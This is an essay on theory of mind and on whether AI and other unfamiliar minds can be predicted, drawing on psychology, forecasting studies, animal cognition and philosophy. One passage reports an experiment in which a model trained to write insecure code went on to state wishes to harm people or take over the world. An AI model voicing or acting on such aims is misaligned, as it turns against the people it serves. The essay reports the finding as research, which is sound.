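# Why Non-Human Minds Are Hard to Understand, and What That Means for Predicting AI

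## The argument and the terms it depends on

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and feelings to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Almost everyone past early childhood has it and uses it in activities as ordinary as driving, parenting and playing cards. Philosophers and psychologists have studied it mainly in people who are reading other people. The subject now has practical importance because companies run AI software that holds conversations, writes programs and carries out long tasks with little supervision, and somebody has to judge what it will do next. Many writers doubt that anybody can. They reason that because people often misread one another, a mind of another kind must be harder to read and to control.

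Some people extend the worry to merged minds, hypothetical intelligences in which a human brain and an AI would work as one decision-maker. Such a mind would have some human ways of thinking and lack others, so an observer might find it familiar at some times and baffling at others.

The literature scholar Kanta Dihal summarizes the argument in LiveWire's *Can We Understand Other Minds?*: if people cannot comprehend other people, they have little hope of comprehending animals, AI or aliens. The full argument has five steps.

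1. People understand one another's behaviour only in part. This is an empirical claim, and psychologists can test it by asking people to judge what others think or will do.
2. The understanding that people do have rests on their likeness to one another. This is also an empirical claim, about how mind-reading works, and theorists dispute it.
3. AI systems and merged minds are less like people than people are like one another. For AI the claim is empirical; for merged minds it is conjecture.
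4. The behaviour of such minds is therefore harder to anticipate than human behaviour. This is an inference from the three claims above.
5. What people cannot anticipate, they will find harder to control. This is a further inference, and it needs a premise of its own about how control works.

The argument depends less on people's errors in reading one another than their place at the head of the list suggests. If people read one another perfectly, but only because they are alike, unfamiliar minds would still be harder to read. Nor do these errors support the conclusion by themselves. An engineer can predict an aeroplane's behaviour better than a colleague's, even though the aeroplane is nothing like the engineer. The conclusion follows only if likeness is the main source of people's understanding and nothing else can make up for its absence. The main objection is that researchers can make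 up for it by copying a machine, rerunning it and inspecting its insides, which they cannot do with a person.

The argument also has a gap between prediction and control, because we can control something without predicting its behavior in detail. A farmer can keep a bull behind a fence without being able to read its moods. The farmer still needs to know how hard a bull can push, but that takes much less detailed foresight than reading the bull's mind.

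### Sharing a point of view, explaining and predicting

The argument is appealing partly because the word "understand" has several meanings. Understanding a mind can mean knowing what its experience is like from within, being able to explain what it did by giving its reasons or causes, or being able to predict what it will do.

A dog owner can predict what her dog will do without knowing why it does it or what its experience is like. She knows that the dog will run to the door when she picks up the lead, and that it will stop at a certain gatepost for half a minute. She has no idea what smelling that gatepost is like. She thinks the dog is finding out who has passed, but her prediction holds even if she is wrong, because she bases it on hundreds of earlier walks. In an unfamiliar town those walks would help her less, and a correct explanation would start to improve her predictions.

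People can also explain actions they didn't predict. When a man leaves a steady job, his friends can often give good reasons for it afterwards, though few of them expected it.

These differences are easy to miss in everyday life because a single attribution is often enough for explanation, prediction and coordination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the local shop. Anyone who knows this can explain why Steve has gone out, predict where he is heading, and arrange to meet him there.

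Dihal's evidence comes from fiction and mostly concerns whether we can share another's point of view. She argues that male novelists describe women's bodies in detail but their minds badly. The English edition of Liu Cixin's trilogy that begins with *The Three-Body Problem* has footnotes explaining the motives of its Chinese characters but none for its aliens, which suggests to her how much explaining real aliens would need. These are good examples of failed imagination but weak evidence about prediction, since a novelist who cannot convey what it is like to be his wife may still know how she will vote. Dihal accepts the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that a human being cannot know what it is like to be a bat, but she points out that people still nurse orphaned bats. To do so, they must be able to predict much of what the animal will eat and what will frighten it.

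### Two accounts of mind-reading

How much likeness matters depends on how people read minds, and there are two standard accounts of this. According to the simulation account, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced in its modern form in 1986, a person predicts another mind by imagining what she would do in its place. To predict her opponent's next move, a chess player imagines playing the other side. She imagines having the beliefs and goals she thinks the opponent has, decides on a move using the same faculty that makes her own decisions, and attributes that decision to the opponent instead of acting on it. She needs no general knowledge of psychology, because she uses her own mind as a model of the opponent's.

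The rival account, which philosophers call theory-theory, holds that people have a body of largely unconscious knowledge about minds and reason from it. One of its laws might be that someone who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide to take that action. People could then predict that a neighbour who wants a newspaper and believes the corner shop sells it will decide to go there. Some theorists think children build up this knowledge as scientists do, by testing and revising hypotheses, while others think much of it is innate. The term "theory of mind" has the drawback of seeming to favour this account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* points out, but here it refers to the ability, however the ability works.

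Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of forecasting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate from the specifications and aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and test it. When one person simulates another, the predictor's own mind already serves as the model. A model is only useful if it resembles the thing it stands for, so likeness matters much more to simulation than to theory.

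Daniel Dennett objected to the idea of simulation in 1987. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows of physics. He argued that pretending to have another person's beliefs depends on theory in the same way. Heal and Alvin Goldman agreed about bridges, but replied that people are alike enough for one person to run a process similar to another's without a theory to guide it. Because their defense of simulation depends on this similarity, it doesn't extend to anything radically different from us. Someone who tries to imagine being a very foreign system is relying on a theory of that system, whether or not she notices.

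Someone who predicts another person's behavior by simulating that person may well not notice when the two of them differ. Frank Jackson objected that a simulator must at least assume that the other person resembles her, which would already be a piece of theory. One answer is that the likeness has to exist, but nobody has to know about it. If that is correct, simulation will produce a prediction just as readily when the likeness is missing. Simulation theorists expect this kind of error. On their account, people begin by attributing their own current states to others and adjust only when they perceive a relevant difference. The adjustment takes effort because they have to hold back what they know and want. One familiar result is the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what one knows oneself.

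People also readily see minds in things that aren't human. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants animated films of geometric shapes, and nearly all described the shapes as agents with motives and purposes. This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental traits to something that is not human, whether or not it has them. The ease with which people do this is not evidence that the attributions are correct.

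Heal also argued that, even among humans, simulation works only for rational steps between thoughts. If someone wants sushi and believes that she can order it by calling a certain restaurant, anyone can predict that she will call by imagining the same want and belief. But predicting how a drug will affect her requires knowing what the drug does. By Heal's test, how far simulation can predict an AI system depends on how much of its behaviour consists of steps that a reasonable person would take from the same goals and information, rather than on how strange the system is overall.

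Using a theory only partly avoids the problem of likeness. If people inherit their laws of the mind or learn them from dealing with other people, those laws may fail for something that isn't a person. But a theory can improve as evidence about the new thing comes in, whereas nobody can replace her own decision-making with a machine's. Many theorists now combine the two accounts, though they disagree about how to establish the role of each. Goldman treats this as a question for experiment, while Heal has argued that reflection alone shows simulation to have a substantial role. On any of the combined views, the claim that understanding rests on likeness is only partly true. It applies best to quick, imaginative understanding and least to what people work out slowly from a record of behaviour.

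### How developers make a language model and turn it into an agent

The AI systems at issue are mostly large language models, neural networks that developers train to continue text and then usually train further to act as assistants. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes how developers build these models. They first collect and filter an immense amount of material from the internet. Then, in pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

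The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. In post-training, developers train it on examples chosen for a particular purpose and apply reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized outputs less likely. The reward may reflect people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also learn this way to write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action.

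An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding software that connects it to tools such as a memory, a web browser and the controls of a computer. The user states a goal in ordinary language. The model produces a plan and a request to use a tool, and the software carries out the request and returns the result. This cycle repeats with far less human help than a chatbot needs.

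Nobody writes down what a language model should do in each situation. Programmers can usually trace a surprising result in ordinary software to a line of code. The makers of a language model choose the data, the rewards and the training algorithm, and training produces the weights that determine the model's behaviour. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed", the product of one straightforward step that computers repeat enormously many times. He regards large training runs as experiments and admits that their results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes shaping a model's character as "more of an art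 than a science".

Much of the uncertainty concerns generalisation, the way behaviour learned in some situations carries over to new ones. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The model then also produced statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. When researchers used the same code but changed the prompts to ask for insecure code, this wider change did not appear. In both versions, the researchers could not choose how the model would generalise, even though they had selected every training example.

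Marks and his co-authors explain the result through the model's persona, the character it displays. To continue stories and forum threads well, a model has to represent the beliefs and aims of the people in them. Post-training then refines one such character, the Assistant. Insecure code that nobody requested is the sort of thing a malicious person would write, so training on it makes the Assistant more like such a person. If this account is correct, it weakens the claim that AI is unlike people. Users would be dealing with a character based on people, and reasoning about it roughly as they would about a person should often predict its behavior correctly.

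Pachocki comes to nearly the opposite view. He argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so nobody can assume that it will generalise from human principles in a human way. But different origins can still lead to similar behaviour, especially when the machine learned from human writing. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how complete their account is, and *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short summary of their work, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make future systems less like human characters.

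One of their examples fits both positions. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The message sounds entirely human, yet someone who tried to predict it by imagining herself as a program with no body would have been unlikely to think of the blazer. She would have done better with the simple theory that a model trained on human writing will sometimes describe itself as human.

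## How accurately people read other people and animals

Psychologists test how well people understand one another mainly by asking an observer what someone is thinking or feeling at a particular moment, or by asking the observer to predict what people will do. Scores fall well short of perfect on nearly all of these tests, which supports the first step of the argument. The tests give less support to the second step, that people understand one another because they are alike.

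### Reading what another person is thinking

William Ickes, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Arlington, devised the best-known test of what he calls empathic accuracy, the ability to infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings. Doubts about method had held back research on this ability for years, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* presents his work as an example of the field's revival.

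One test of how accurately people read each other starts with a recorded conversation between two people. Afterwards, in separate rooms, each watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a distinct thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Each then watches it again, and it stops where the partner stopped it so that they can guess what the partner had in mind. Raters give each guess points for how closely it matches the partner's note, and the points are converted to a score from 0 (no accuracy) to 100 (perfect accuracy).

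In an interview with Bye (2011), Ickes said that two strangers score about 20 on average in a first conversation, and two close friends about 30. Married couples score about the same as friends or slightly higher. Someone who relies only on the general theme of the conversation and on stereotypes about the partner scores about 5. The highest scores seem to be around 60.

These scores are low partly because the test is hard. It requires people to infer each other's passing thoughts, and most everyday predictions require much less. For example, a man chatting to a stranger may suddenly wonder whether he locked his car, with no sign of it in his face or words. The stranger loses points for missing this thought, but she can still predict that he will answer her next question and stay in his seat.

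Accuracy on such tests depends heavily on what the other person reveals. Hall and Marianne Schmid Mast found in 2007 that words contribute most to empathic accuracy, followed by tone of voice, then what the observer can see. In 2008, Zaki and his colleagues had observers continuously rate how good or bad another person felt. Observers who tended to share other people's emotions were no more accurate than others overall, and did better only with people who expressed their emotions openly.

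False beliefs about the other person can also lower accuracy. Ickes and his colleagues showed married men videotapes of a woman telling a therapist about her marital problems. Abusive husbands tended to believe that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men. When the woman became distressed, these men reported contempt for her and judged her thoughts much less accurately than other husbands did. The two groups were equally similar to the woman but differed in their beliefs about women and their feelings about her distress.

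In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley tested whether imagining oneself in another person's place helps people read that person accurately. About two thirds of the 336 people they surveyed beforehand expected that it would. In the first 15 of their 25 experiments, participants took standard tests of reading strangers, such as naming the emotion in a photographed face, telling a genuine smile from a fake one or detecting a lie. Some were told to put themselves in the other person's shoes. They reported trying harder to do so than the other participants did, but they were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The loss was not consistent across experiments, but there was no sign of a general gain.

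Nine further experiments, in which people predicted the tastes and opinions of partners or strangers, also found no benefit. In one, participants predicted how somebody would rate 21 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale, a task on which random guessing would get 3 ratings exactly right on average. Without special instructions, people predicting a romantic partner got 4.6 exactly right on average, and people predicting a stranger got 3.4. The partners did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses, with a correlation of 0.33 between their predictions and the real answers, against 0.07 for strangers. But they believed they had got 13.4 answers exactly right, while those predicting strangers believed they had got 8.3. Knowing someone well had raised the number of answers people thought they got right by about five, and the number they actually got right by about one.

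The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's ratings of 20 statements. Those who used any strategy they liked got an average of 4.9 exactly right. Those who first spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got 4.0. Those who spent that time asking their partner about the statements got 8.6. Some participants could ask about only half of the statements, and they improved only on that half. The statements came from a questionnaire designed so that one answer would reveal little about the next. Participants were about equally confident whichever strategy they used. Epley and Eyal, in *Through a looking glass, darkly* (2019), likewise conclude that people can seldom tell when their method works.

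This suggests that more imagining is of little use without more information. It doesn't refute the simulation account, because people may imagine themselves in a partner's place without being told to. Similarity can still help. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which spouses would have predicted each other better if they had assumed they agreed on everything. But a stranger who knew one spouse's answers could have made the same assumption, so using the similarity didn't require sharing the couple's point of view.

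### Forecasting what people will do

People can forecast behaviour quite well when they know what situation others will face and have to predict only an average. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic economists, behavioural economists and psychologists to forecast how hard people would work under 15 treatments, which included monetary and non-monetary incentives. The work was pressing the A and B keys on a keyboard quickly (Pope, 2017, *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better*). The experts' average forecast came close to the real results and beat 96 per cent of the individual forecasts, because one expert's overestimate tended to cancel another's underestimate.

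*Predicting Experimental Results* compared experts' predictions with those of PhD students, undergraduates, MBA students and an online sample. The experts as a group came closer to the true figures than the non-experts but were no better at ranking the treatments by effectiveness. An expert's academic rank, field and number of citations were unrelated to accuracy.

Social scientists did worse at forecasting changes in a whole society. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two forecasting tournaments. In the first, 86 teams received past data and forecast measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States for each month of the coming year. On average they were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming the future will match the historical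 average, or than the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public. A second tournament six months later, with 120 teams, had a similar result. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, used simple models and relied on past data. The forecasts started in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had just made the recent past a poor guide. Unlike DellaVigna and Pope's experts, who knew exactly what their participants would face, the teams had to predict what would happen to the country as well as how people would react.

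Individual lives are harder still. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, invited other researchers to use its data to predict six outcomes at age 15. These were the child's school grades and grit, the family's material hardship, whether it had gone through an eviction, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. The 160 teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, mostly from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine. They also had the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, from which their models could learn. The organisers kept back other families' outcomes and used them to score the predictions:

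R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the prediction) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A score of 0 means a prediction is no better than giving every family the average, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status, her education and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that the scores for the yes-or-no outcomes are hard to compare, partly because some of the events were much rarer than others. In the training data, only 6 per cent of families had been evicted, while 23 per cent of carers had taken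 job training.

The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the actual outcomes. This suggests that the main limit on accuracy was the information in the data, or how much anyone could learn from it, rather than any team's choice of method.

By then researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using data from the same study. Salganik and colleagues ask how the predictions could be so weak if these articles had produced understanding. Perhaps social scientists understand children's lives less well than they thought. Or perhaps prediction is a poor measure of understanding, since a researcher can accurately describe the wealth gap between black and white Americans without being able to predict how rich any one person is. Their understanding may also be correct but incomplete, because it lacks a theory of why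 such outcomes are hard to predict.

Individual choices are more predictable in the laboratory, where a person faces a few clear options and researchers know what she has just seen and done. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues built to predict such choices. They further trained Llama, a large language model from Meta, on records of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than psychologists' existing models of the same task did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a two-option gambling game.

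Centaur is evidence against the idea that only a similar mind can predict people, although it was built on Llama, which had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Its critics doubt that it reproduces human thinking. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a short-term memory test, where people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for several tasks with an instruction to always answer with one particular letter. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often continued to favour the choices that people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned statistical patterns in the records that let it predict those choices without using the instructions. If so, it may go wrong when those patterns no longer hold, even if it predicts familiar kinds of experiment well.

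### Ignorance and noise

Forecasters may have failed to predict individual lives because they lacked information that somebody could in principle obtain, or because the outcomes depended on chance events that no observer could foresee. These two explanations have very different implications for understanding other minds. VentureBeat's *AI is bad at predicting GPA, grit, eviction, job training, layoffs* quotes Sara McLanahan, who helped lead the Fragile Families project, as saying it was too early to know whether luck or some missing variable was to blame.

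Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, took up the question for school grades. They began by splitting the expected error of any forecast into two parts. Let X stand for everything the data record about a child, Y for her grades and f(X) for the forecast. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term on the right is the spread of grades among children with identical records. No method can remove it, because any method must give these children the same forecast. The second term measures how far the forecast is from the true average grade for such children, and better methods or data on more families can reduce it.

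The first term, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, is irreducible only for someone who has just these data. To find out what it contained, they interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. A girl they call Lola had average grades of 3.75 on a four-point scale, against a prediction of 3.04. When her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour had got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had provided an address that got her into a better school. The survey had not recorded this support, but an interviewer could have asked about it. Another girl, Hennessey, had average grades of 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. She had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the worst answer available, but they fought physically and her mother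 sometimes threw her out of the house.

Other causes arose after age nine, so no survey at that age could have recorded them. Bella had a happy childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles attended an online school and usually did well when he worked at the dining-room table. In the one term that counted for the study, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother put a stop to it, and his grades recovered.

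Collecting more information would not necessarily solve the problem. The interviews produced no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because different things mattered for different children. Each added variable also makes it harder to learn what the variables mean in combination. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so a forecaster would have almost no similar cases to learn from. Much of the missing knowledge can therefore be gained about one well-known child, but gaining it about thousands is very hard.

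A different kind of information may improve predictions more than additional survey questions would. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) reports that essays by members of a British group born in 1958 could be used to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. The study covers only people born in one country in one year, and it does not show what in the essays makes the predictions work.

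Some uncertainty might remain even for an observer with perfect instruments. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so a small measurement error soon ruins the forecast. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence that parts of the nervous system are chaotic. Single neurons can fire chaotically under conditions close to those in a living animal. The retina responds chaotically to a light that flashes more than about 15 times a second. Electrical recordings from the scalp are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, when uncertainty about the brain's state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic, because some kinds of random noise produce similar recordings.

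AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict a human brain. But predicting what a person will do requires far less. A commuter's neurons may fire unpredictably from one second to the next, but she will still catch the same train tomorrow, because her habits, the timetable and her employer keep her behaviour regular. AI Impacts also acknowledges that chaos at a small scale can average out at a larger one.

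The outcomes in the families' stories depended on a helpful neighbour, a violent home, a death and a basement, and chaos in the brain is not needed to explain any of them. In these cases, ignorance explains more of the shortfall than noise in the child's own mind does, though we cannot tell from the interviews exactly how much. Much of this ignorance was about what would happen around the child in the following years, and even a perfect understanding of her mind at nine would not have revealed that.

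### Horses, apes and dogs

An animal cannot write down what it was thinking, so researchers need other ways to check people's claims about it. The best-known check involved Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin. In the early 1900s his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him as able to do arithmetic and answer by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. Hans could answer strangers even when von Osten was away.

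The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans was right about nine times in ten when the questioner knew the answer, but less than one time in ten when the questioner did not. He also failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when they raised their heads. Pfungst could make him start and stop by making these movements deliberately, without asking anything. Pfungst later took the horse's part, tapping out numbers that other people were only thinking of, and found that most of them made the same movements without knowing it.

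Before these tests, someone who believed that Hans could do arithmetic would have predicted his answers very well. That belief was wrong, but it gave the right prediction whenever the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, as was usually the case at von Osten's exhibitions. It failed only when Pfungst removed one of these conditions, so that Hans could no longer get the answer by watching people. Liu and Ding's test of Centaur has much the same design, since they also removed the information needed to do the task properly and checked whether performance fell.

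The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule against such mistakes in 1894. According to Morgan's canon, nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head, and a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches. But Morgan had seen Tony lift the latch by accident and then repeat the trick, with many mistakes, over the following weeks. Morgan did not mean the rule to exclude higher faculties where there is independent evidence that an animal has them.

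The primatologist Frans de Waal replied that people also make the opposite mistake. In 1997 he called the refusal to see humanlike traits in animals that have them "anthropodenial". He argued that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are at work. Otherwise, evolution must have produced the same behaviour twice by different means. This argument is strong for chimpanzees but weaker for more distant relatives. It does not apply to machines, so any likeness between them and people would have to come from something else, such as training on human writing.

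Followers of Morgan and de Waal can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour differently and still make the same prediction. Thomas and Veldhuis, in *Can a Robot Guess What You're Thinking?*, describe research by Brian Hare and colleagues in 2000 which suggested that a low-ranking chimpanzee knows when a dominant one cannot see a piece of food, and goes for it then. Computer scientists in Estonia and Germany later trained a neural network to play the low-ranking animal in a simple simulation. The network received only the positions of the rival and the food, and the direction the rival was facing. When those positions never changed, it learned to eat when the rival was looking away and to hold back otherwise. We can predict what both the chimpanzee and the network will do by asking what the rival can see, without supposing that the network has any idea of another mind.

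Untrained people can understand some of what apes communicate. Kirsty Graham and Catherine Hobaiter tested this with an online game, reported in *Towards a great ape dictionary* (2023). The 5,656 participants watched 20 short videos of chimpanzees and bonobos making common gestures, and chose one of four possible meanings for each. Field researchers had already worked out the meanings by recording which response made an ape stop gesturing. A loud, exaggerated scratch, for example, is a request for grooming. Participants who saw only the videos were right about 52 per cent of the time, and those who also read a line about what the apes had been doing were right about 57 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The experiment could not show whether people inherited an understanding of these gestures from an ancestor they share with apes or were using a more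 general skill at interpreting bodies and situations.

Information about the situation mattered little in the ape experiment, but it determined how people judged a dog. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne, in their 2025 paper *Barking up the wrong tree*, filmed one dog in situations they expected to please it, such as seeing its lead, and in others they expected to upset it, such as being scolded or approached by a vacuum cleaner. When participants could see the whole scene, they rated the dog as happier in the pleasant situations. When everything except the dog was blacked out, they could hardly tell the difference. When the researchers edited the videos to combine the dog's reaction to something pleasant with an unpleasant scene, or the reverse, participants' ratings followed the scene.

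The study used only one dog, and Molinaro and Wynne themselves had to infer its feelings from the situation. It is therefore better evidence of what people base their judgments on than of how often those judgments are wrong. Outside a laboratory, a dog that sees its lead is usually about to go for a walk, so an owner who judges its feelings by the lead will usually be right. She could be wrong when the dog reacts unusually, because she may not be looking at its reaction.

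### Whether accuracy falls with distance from the human case

If likeness were the main source of accuracy, people should read other people best, apes less well and dogs worse still. The results fit this order only loosely. The best evidence for it is that people understood the gestures of apes, their closest living relatives, without practice. Dogs are more distant relatives, and people found one dog hard to read from its body alone, even though the two species have long lived together. But the tests are too different for their scores to be compared directly. Choosing one of four meanings is much easier than writing down a stranger's passing thought, so a low score on the harder test does not show that apes are easier to read than people.

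Many of the studies of people also don't separate the effects of similarity and familiarity. Friends do better than strangers on Ickes's test, but a friend has had years to gather information and may not be any more similar. When researchers separated the two, as in the experiment with couples, information made the larger difference. Five minutes of asking questions raised the correlation between predicted and real opinions from 0.50 to 0.81. Animals cannot answer such questions, so accuracy may fall with distance partly because there is no shared language. This would be a problem with cats and octopuses, but not in the same way with every unfamiliar mind.

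Accuracy need not fall when an observer can run controlled tests. Once Pfungst had found the right cues, he could predict when Hans would start and stop tapping. In the last couples experiment, people who relied on what they already knew predicted only about five of their partner's 20 opinions exactly. Hans's tapping was far simpler to predict than a person's opinions, but Pfungst could also run tests that few spouses can. He could put blinkers on the horse, change one thing at a time and repeat the question as often as he liked.

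## Philosophical arguments about whether unfamiliar minds can be understood

Pfungst could work out how the horse Clever Hans answered questions because Hans was responding to people's movements, which Pfungst could see and control. Some philosophers argue that tests could never reveal part of another mind, because people couldn't imagine its experience or would lack the concepts it used. Even if such an argument is sound, it may matter little for prediction, since an observer can do without knowing much of what a mind contains.

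### Experiences that people cannot imagine

Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argued that people can form only a schematic idea of a bat's experience. He held that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. He assumed that bats have experience, since they are mammals. But most bats perceive the world by sending out high-pitched shrieks and detecting the echoes, and no human sense works this way. Nagel claimed that to form an idea of an experience, a person has to take up the point of view of whoever has it, at least roughly, and she can build that point of view only from her own experiences. If she imagines hanging upside down in an attic all day, she learns at most what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does.

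Nagel concluded that some facts may be permanently beyond human concepts because of the way people are built. The limit is a matter of degree, and it also exists between people. He could not imagine, for example, the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth. He also wondered whether knowing what it is like for blind people to find objects by making clicks would let someone roughly imagine a bat's experience.

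Even if Nagel is right that sharing a creature's point of view depends on being like it, his own paper contains most of the reasons why we can predict its behaviour without being like it. He accepts that conscious states cause behaviour and that people can describe these states by what they do. He denies only that such a description is complete. He describes bat sonar as a kind of three-dimensional forward perception that lets the animal judge distance, size, shape, motion and texture. Anyone who knows this can predict that a bat will swerve around a post in total darkness, without any idea of what the echo is like for the bat. Nagel also sees no comparable obstacle to learning how a bat's nervous system works.

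People could predict some of what bats do long before they could explain it. In the 1790s Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats still avoided obstacles, and Louis Jurine found that bats with plugged ears flew into them. Either man could have predicted which bats would hit obstacles, though neither knew about ultrasound, which G. W. Pierce and Donald Griffin first detected in bats' cries in 1938.

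Nagel's argument counts against simulating a bat's mind, but it doesn't show that bats are unpredictable. That conclusion would also require the unimaginable part of their experience to change their behaviour in ways that no observation or experiment could reveal. Nagel doesn't argue for this, and he even doubts that merely having experience implies anything about how an organism behaves.

### Languages that people cannot translate

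We might also fail to understand a mind because it thought in concepts we lacked. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that nobody can make sense of the extreme form of this idea. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. In the extreme case, two schemes would differ completely, so beliefs formed in one would have no counterparts in the other.

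Davidson's case rests on how an interpreter could learn a language with no dictionary or bilingual speaker. To work out what a speaker's sentences mean, she must already know a good deal about what he believes, but she can't learn his beliefs in any detail until she understands his sentences. Davidson gives an example from sailing. Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. If a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a "yawl", he may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word differently from you. You reach that conclusion by assuming he is right about what is in front of him.

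An interpreter who doesn't know a speaker's language has to assume that nearly everything he says is true. She notes which sentences he accepts as true and in what circumstances, and matches them with things she believes are true in those circumstances. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson thought interpreters have no choice but to make it, because they cannot identify any of a speaker's mistakes until they have matched most of his sentences with truths.

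His argument against wholly alien concepts then runs as follows.

1. A completely different conceptual scheme would belong to a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To count as a scheme for describing the world, that language would have to consist largely of sentences that its speakers hold true and that are true.
3. We have no grasp of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true that is independent of translating it.
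4. The idea of a language that is largely true but untranslatable therefore makes no sense.

The third step comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for each sentence in the language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence quoted in the first.

Davidson also considers a chain of languages in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating anything. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly. He accepts that smaller failures of translation make sense, but only because so much else translates. Even then, we need not conclude that the speakers have different concepts rather than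 different beliefs.

If Davidson is right, anything we can recognise as a thinking speaker must agree with us about most ordinary matters, which lets us make many predictions. For example, a speaker who wants to cross a river and believes that the bridge has collapsed will probably look for another way across, wherever the speaker comes from. But the argument doesn't guarantee that a given machine is a speaker in this sense. A machine with no beliefs at all could still do great damage, and the principle of charity wouldn't help us anticipate it. Two speakers can also agree about most things and still disagree about the one that matters, as when a guest and his host agree about everything in the house except whether the guest may read the letters in the desk.

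Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, but these are hard to identify for a language model, which can write fluently as a character who believes almost anything. Although its sentences are easy to translate, we may not know which of them, if any, express something that guides its actions.

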